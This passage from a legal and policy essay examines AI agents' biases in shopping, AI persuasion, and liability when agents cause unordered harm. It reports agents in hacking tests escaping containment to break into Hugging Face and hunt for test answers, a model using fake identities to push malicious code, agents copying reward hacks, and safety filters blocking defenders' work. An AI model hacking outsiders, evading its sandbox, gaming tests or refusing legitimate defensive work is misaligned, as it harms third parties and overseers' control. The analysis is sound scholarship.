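| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a statistical model in which each feature multiplies a product's odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, which become 2.89 to 9, or a 24.3% chance.

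All three models also favoured products in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the seller could add only about 17%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns. The models were less likely to choose products labelled as adverts, but paying for an advert usually gets a product a better position, which may more than make up for the effect of the label.

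Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some of the position effect remained. The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit budget. On this evidence, an agent with a £250 limit would usually stay within it, but might still choose a £240 fare over a £190 one because of where the travel site displayed it.

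Microsoft researchers found a different bias, toward the first offer an agent receives. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors in a simulated market, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers. Depending on the model and the market, the customers' agents took the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, and hardly ever took the third. The researchers estimate that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a good offer did. Taking the first of several equally good offers does not harm the user, so the harm depends on how often a better one arrives later.

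More choice didn't help either. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The two studies differ on whether position affects what a model chooses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured some positions on the page of eight products, but chose almost evenly between three identical businesses in Microsoft's search results. A bias measured in one shop may not carry over to another, or persist after a model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release.

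Developers have since replaced all of these models, and some weaknesses may have lessened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude model in Microsoft's study, resisted every fake review, false credential and hidden instruction that the researchers tried. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, found the preference for early options again in October 2026.

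### The same bias in a million purchases

Suppose an AI agent built on a model like Claude Sonnet 4 makes one purchase for each of a million people, and each time the shop puts an "Overall Pick" label on a product that costs £5 more than an equally good one. If the label raises that product's share of purchases from 10% to 24.3%, about 143,000 more people get the more expensive product. Together they lose £715,000, but each loses only £5 and has a product that works.

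This looks much like the harm from a feed. Hardly anyone notices it, it can't be proved from any single purchase, and its size depends on a setting that affects everyone at once. Human shoppers have biases too, but their biases differ, and some people scroll to the bottom of the page. Agents built on the same model tend to share a bias. Almost all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues relied on one of three model families, so a single update could move a large part of a market overnight.

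However, the harm from a biased agent is easier to prove than the harm from a feed. Every purchase has a price and a date, and somebody could reconstruct the list of alternatives. A regulator with these records could estimate the loss in pounds and order the provider to repay it, which isn't possible when a feed changes people's political mood. The bias also harms rival sellers, and one that loses 143,000 sales has enough money to hire a lawyer and far more reason to complain than any single buyer.

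### Open and covert persuasion

An agent with standing permission to buy can do so without persuading its user, but an agent that needs approval has to persuade them first, and AI systems can be very persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems moved people's opinions on British political issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with a chat on an unrelated subject.

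Those donations had a date, a recipient and a cost, although the AI only talked. So these features alone don't distinguish acting from influencing. It also matters who made the final decision. The donors chose to give, while the Lisbon user never chose the £410 ticket.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. A short approval screen with the dates and the price may therefore protect users better than a long explanation from the agent.

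The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. The fading matters less for a purchase, because an agent needs the user's agreement only long enough to pay.

Covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

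One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments were also brief, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. Some people also noticed, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

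These results are reassuring about elections, but much less so about shopping. A political chatbot can influence people only when the conversation turns to politics, while a shopping agent has a chance to influence its user every time they want to buy something. The agent can also affect what the user buys without changing their mind, for example by leaving out a cheaper fare.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises an experiment closer to this situation, in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book. People picked sponsored books much more often when an AI assistant promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently. But when the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, they found no significant sign that people whose assistant had promoted sponsored books valued their choices less. An assistant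 can change what people buy without clearly making them worse off, which would make it hard for a user to claim compensation.

*Selective Elicitation* also uses a simulation to study how an agent might steer a user through the questions it chooses to ask. An agent that asks about legroom and departure times, but never about price, could choose an expensive flight that matches every preference the user stated.

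### When the audience is an agent

Recommender systems increasingly have to serve AI agents as well as people. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects this change to affect shopping and booking much more than entertainment. People may be happy to let software find them a flight, but they want to watch films themselves.

A travel site can use large pictures and countdown timers to sell people a flight. An agent might instead send the same requirements, such as "Lisbon, under £250, one bag", to several competing sites and rank the answers itself. Pictures would then matter less, and sellers would have a reason to write descriptions for software.

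Allouah and colleagues tested how well this works by giving an AI model the sales figures for a page of products and asking it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests and a large difference in the rest. In the most extreme case, it raised a phone cover's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points with no change to the product or its price.

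An agent can also work against a platform's ranking. *AgentRecommender* (2026) describes an agent that explores a service's recommendations and shows its user only the items that meet the user's requirements. The agent succeeded for films, music and shopping, even where the services' own recommendations didn't meet those requirements. This suggests that agents may influence entertainment more than Sun expects, since a person can let software choose a film and still watch it themselves.

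Agents acting for individual users may also influence what other people see. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, popularity explained the agents' behaviour better than individual taste did. If many agents browse an ordinary shop or social network and the platform mistakes them for people, their clicks could make its recommendations less personal for everyone.

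Platform law doesn't fit well when an agent uses a platform for someone. A rule that a platform must explain its ranking assumes that a person will read the explanation. If an agent reads the list, the user may need the agent to pass on the explanation or to use it when comparing sites. It is also unclear whether a ban on deceptive design protects a user when a page they never saw deceives their agent.

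### Which questions depend on the act

The distinction between acting and influencing is useful for some legal questions and misleading for others.

| Legal question | What it depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user owe the airline £410? | The act | The answer depends on what the user permitted and what the airline knew |
| Must the agent ask before a non-refundable purchase? | The act | The risk comes from a payment that is hard to reverse |
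| Must a platform explain or change how it ranks posts? | The influence | The harm is an average effect on many people, with no transaction to undo |
| May a chatbot secretly promote a political view? | The influence | The user makes no purchase and may never notice |
| May a provider earn more from one fare than from another? | Both | The payment shows the loss, but only the pattern of choices shows the bias |
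| Does the user's approval count if the agent left out a cheaper fare? | Both | The user agreed to the purchase, but the agent chose what they saw |
| May a shop write labels or hidden text to sway agents? | Both | The shop influences the agent, and the agent spends the user's money |

Separate rules for AI agents are easiest to justify for questions about acts, because a feed raises almost none of them. For questions that depend on both acting and influencing, a law that covered only unauthorised purchases would leave out the £240 ticket, which the user had authorised, and one that covered only ranking would leave out the payment. Duties against self-dealing, such as those in Senator Warner's bill, come closest to covering both the ranking and the payment, but they would still allow a bias that doesn't benefit the provider, such as a preference for the top row.

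How strict the rules on agents' choices should be depends on facts that nobody has measured well, including how much money a bias costs. *A Cue's Hidden Price* offers a way to measure this by varying the price of a product with a persuasive label until an agent chooses it as often as the alternative. Regulators can probably ignore a label worth 20p, but not one worth £50 on a flight. They would need to repeat the test on agents that people use, and after every major update, because the laboratory results vary so much between models.

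It is also unknown whether agents choose worse than people do. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, who also favour the top of a page and trust a shop's recommendations. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) adapts an experiment first run on people. An agent buys six products in a simulated grocery shop. The shop either preselects one product of each kind or labels it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Running the same test on people and on current agents would show whether shoppers are easier to steer when they delegate to an agent.

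As a third measurement, providers could report from their own records how often users reject the option an agent ranks first, and whether they do so more often when they can see the alternatives. An approved purchase is largely the user's own decision if users regularly overrule their agents, but if they almost never do, the agent's ranking determines what they buy, and the law has less reason to treat their approval as a choice.

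## Who answers for acts nobody ordered

Liability is hardest to assign when an AI agent harms a third party by doing something that neither the user nor the provider asked for or foresaw. By contrast, a user who accepts whatever the agent ranks first has at least agreed to a purchase.

Suppose the agent looking for a Lisbon flight finds nothing under £250. It comes across a stranger's leaked password on the web, logs in to the stranger's airline account and pays with their air miles. Neither the user nor the provider intended the agent to steal. The stranger has no contract with the user, the provider or the developer, whereas a person who loses money through an agent's ordinary mistake, such as booking the wrong week, usually has a contract with somebody.

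The air miles are invented, but in July 2026 AI agents under test did comparable things to real organisations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials but, as far as the company could tell, did not tamper with the site's public models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not yet know who was behind it.

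The agents were OpenAI's. Its security staff noticed unusual activity on their own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had been taking a test of hacking skill with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

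The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, and the grading didn't check how they had found it, though their written reasoning shows they expected it to.

OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four online services other than Hugging Face. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

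OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". It admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood the significance. It locked away the research model, paused some training and helped Hugging Face investigate. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

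### A test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a simulated hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

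In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

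AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled this behaviour. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to clean up and notify the people involved.

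In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely. In October, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside one from AISI.

### Crimes that require intent

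If an OpenAI employee had knowingly broken into Hugging Face's computers, prosecutors would have had a fairly simple case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that doing so would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. But the Act requires intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible way around this. One provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that disabling a very capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could be reckless. They cite United States v. Morris (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university and military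 computers.

A weakness of the argument is that the Act still requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried, inadequately, to contain its agents. Hugging Face would have the same problem if it sued under the Act, because a civil claim requires a violation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

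A prosecutor might look for intent in what the agents wrote. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that it still had a goal to reach. If an employee had written that in an email, it would be strong evidence of intent. But courts generally attribute knowledge to a company through the people who work for it, not through its software. In the Quoine case, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known. A court applying that test here would consider what OpenAI's engineers knew, and they did not know about the intrusion while it was happening.

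A model's statements may also be a poor guide to its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they inserted, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

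A person who answered correctly and then attacked would plainly have known what they were doing, but it is much less clear that a model's answer to a direct question shows what guided its actions in the middle of a long task.

British law may have a similar gap. The UK law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the Hugging Face case raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime, a question Parliament did not consider when it passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

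### What a careful company would have foreseen

Negligence doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when one fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

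By that standard, OpenAI would struggle to call the intrusion unforeseeable. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that researchers, including some from OpenAI, had published a paper on the same test in May. The paper reported that GPT-5.5 had found 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different weakness from the assigned one. OpenAI's staff then saw the unauthorised internet access themselves.

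OpenAI already monitored agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A precaution a company takes elsewhere is good evidence of what reasonable care requires.

AISI has a somewhat better defence. It wrote that the need to tell models not to deceive outsiders had not been clear before, and that the agents went further than it had anticipated. But it conceded that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved. Nobody can use this defence for long, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model carried out these simulated attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

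The stranger with the missing air miles would find it harder than Hugging Face would to hold the provider responsible. Both July incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards off, and AISI had no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere. OpenAI found that the settings of its ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A provider could therefore argue that a reasonable company would not expect an agent that books flights to steal.

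### Several firms and one victim

OpenAI trained the model, chose the safeguards and ran the test, so it would be the obvious defendant if Hugging Face sued. In the AISI case, Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had set the conditions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which control was divided differently. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests that a single partner company had built. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. With some justification, Anthropic could blame the connection and the partner could blame the models for attacking real systems once connected.

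Firms can agree by contract which of them pays. But PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". Where the law allows joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the firms at fault, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves.

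The victim still has to show that the firm is at fault, which is easier if the firm was doing a job for someone else. A US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. A developer that only supplies a model is less directly connected to the harm. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers.

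### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also share fault with one another. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent paused because it recognised it had no permission to run code on the company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part.

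In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code just to pass, which their instructions forbade. Many worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions.

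| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the earlier one | 32% |
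| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Warnings from honest agents reduced copying but did not stop it. When a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

These figures don't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem, so the habit did not always last.

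In Vaid's teams, the agent that cheated first, the automated check that accepted its work and the agents that copied it all contributed to the result. If one company runs all of them, as OpenAI did, a court can hold the company responsible without deciding which agent was at fault. Assigning responsibility would be much harder if the agents belonged to different companies. Suppose a travel site accepts a forged discount code from one provider's agent, and other providers' agents see this and do the same. To divide the loss fairly, a court would need to know what each agent had seen, but the logs of their actions might be spread across several companies. Vaid's networks each used a single model, so the study can't show how readily cheating would spread between products.

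### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. If they applied it to AI agents, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, not that OpenAI should have foreseen them or used a better monitor.

The rule would also change how many risky tests a company runs. Suppose a company runs 100 hacking tests a year. Even with every reasonable precaution, each test has a 1% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $1 million.

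expected harm = 100 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 a year

Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing for harm caused by its tests. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $10,000 per test, so it has a reason to drop any test worth less than that or to find a safer way to run it.

Liability for harm done during a test could deter some tests that might have revealed dangerous behaviour before a model's release. If the law always made the developer pay, Anthropic would be liable even for a test whose conditions AISI had chosen, and it might stop giving outside testers access to models without safeguards. Placing strict liability on whoever runs the test would be fairer, because they can decide whether to connect it to the internet.

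Courts probably couldn't reach this result without a new statute. The existing rule for dangerous activities mainly covers injuries and physical damage to property, while Hugging Face lost staff time and control of some private data.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

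This would add little to Hugging Face's case. OpenAI has not tried to excuse itself by blaming the model, and AB 316 lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, so Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence.

The stranger with the missing air miles might benefit more, because "the agent did it by itself" is probably the first excuse they would hear. AB 316 would bar both the user and the provider from relying on it. But each could still argue that the other was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the theft.

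### Compulsory insurance

Liability is worth little to a victim if the defendant has no money. This is one reason many countries require drivers to have insurance, and governments could require the same of companies that run powerful agents. Without insurance, OpenAI could presumably still pay Hugging Face, but victims of an agent run by a small startup or by someone at home might get nothing.

An insurer would also have reason to inspect a test before covering it, and could ask who was watching the agents and who had the authority to stop them. Given OpenAI's answers in early July, an insurer might have charged a higher premium or refused coverage, and either could have prompted OpenAI to turn on its monitors.

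But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been few cases like this one. A fault in a widely used model could also harm thousands of people on the same day, while an insurer depends on most of its customers not claiming at once. And liability insurance pays only if the insured company is liable, so Hugging Face would still need to win its negligence argument unless the law made liability strict.

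### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers build agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order it. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would break the law out of loyalty to their users. They also suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. A court could then find that an agent had broken a legal duty without first identifying a human who intended the act, though another rule would still have to determine who pays.

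Agents like this could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. This is plausible, since some of OpenAI's agents did refuse to take part, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". The difficulty is making every agent refuse, including those that have spent days on a task with no apparent solution.

A law-following agent must also get the facts right. Mythos 5 often treated the people it attacked as simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also use. An agent that made this mistake could cause the same harm while classifying it as lawful.

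Refusals can also hinder the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

Training may already be making some models better at staying within the rules. Besides reporting Vaid's faulty test every time, Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replay of the AISI incident. However, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. If so, its record in tests may not carry over to everyday tasks such as booking flights.

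### The White House's preference for lawsuits

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration favoured lawsuits over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that David Sacks, who previously led AI policy at the White House, also prefers existing liability law to new regulation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar position in September.

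On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force warned companies against notifying late or failing to take responsibility.

Taken literally, Bessent's principle is close to strict liability, which existing law doesn't generally impose on AI developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under existing law. Lawsuits also depend on victims who want to sue. Hugging Face works with OpenAI and may prefer to keep a good relationship. The maintainer in the AISI case stopped the attack and so has few losses to claim.

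Prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim doesn't want to pursue the case. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. But the order can't remove the hacking statute's requirement of intent.

Stanciuc describes two laws proposed in Congress: a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* covers a third, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI came forward.

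| Proposal | Main rule | Likely effect in a case like Hugging Face's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills | The parties would argue about which limits are reasonable in a test of hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developers are liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness |
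| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Large developers must be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and must report certain grave events | OpenAI would not have to report the intrusion, because the duty excludes structured testing |

The exclusion for testing is a serious flaw in the Kill Switch Act, since both July incidents happened during tests. It also matters for the White House's approach, which relies on lawsuits. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the first three organisations that Claude models entered by mistake had not noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records. Victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, so the approach needs a duty to tell them, whether or not the agent was being tested.

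## Whether a website may refuse a user's agent

Nobody at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's agents permission to enter. A shopping agent usually has permission from the customer whose account it uses, but the company that runs the website may not want it there. The customer can argue that the orders and payment card in the account are theirs. The company can reply that it owns the servers and that the customer accepted its terms.

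This matters to the Lisbon user even if the agent makes no mistakes. If half the airlines refuse AI agents, the agent will compare only the other half's fares, and the user may never learn that it missed a cheaper flight.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading case, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can search and shop on websites. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and repeated this afterwards.

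The companies mainly disagreed about the short line of text, confusingly called a user-agent string, that a browser sends to each website to identify the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or exceeded its authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon could easily show the loss because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

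On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, though she had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

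On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depends on what happens when someone asks the Assistant to find a product.

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser follows the instructions and requests the next page from Amazon.

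Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The court took the clearest account of this from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the access had to be by either the user or Perplexity. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. In the Ninth Circuit's view, the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

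The court also relied on a rule that judges should resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who used Comet might be helping it commit a crime, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to click, and quoted Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court did not choose between the comparisons. This leaves a weak spot in the decision, because the user may only have typed "find me a kettle", while Perplexity's servers chose every click that followed. The more of these choices a provider makes,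 the odder it sounds to say that the user entered the site.

### The older case about Facebook

Ten years earlier, the same court had reached a different result in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go to its users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable under the hacking law, although its users had given permission.

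On this reading, a user's permission is not enough once the site operator has clearly refused. The Amazon decision left that rule in place. Judge Smith pointed out that the court in 2016 had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had focused on authorization. In the new case, Amazon lost on the question of access, so the court did not have to decide whether a customer's permission could override Amazon's refusal.

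*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, distinguishes the cases by the route the messages took. It says Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The table also includes Muse.

| | Power Ventures | Perplexity's Comet | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Collected contacts and caused promotional messages to go to friends | Searches and shops when the user asks | Searches and shops, and can keep working after the user closes the app |
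| Which computer contacts the site | The company's own | The user's | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| How the site operator objected | A letter, then a lawsuit | Warnings before and after launch, then a lawsuit | A request to remove the site, then a block |
| Who accesses the site under the hacking law | The company, as the court assumed | The user, on the evidence so far | No court has decided |

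### What Amazon can still try

The August decision is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. The court left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

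Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their sites. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

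*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. The complaint accused Perplexity of giving the appeals court an account that did not match what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, it could argue that the facts have changed. Constantin adds that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

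Websites have successfully used contract law against automated visitors before. The data company hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an important appeal against LinkedIn under the hacking law. But as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes, a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

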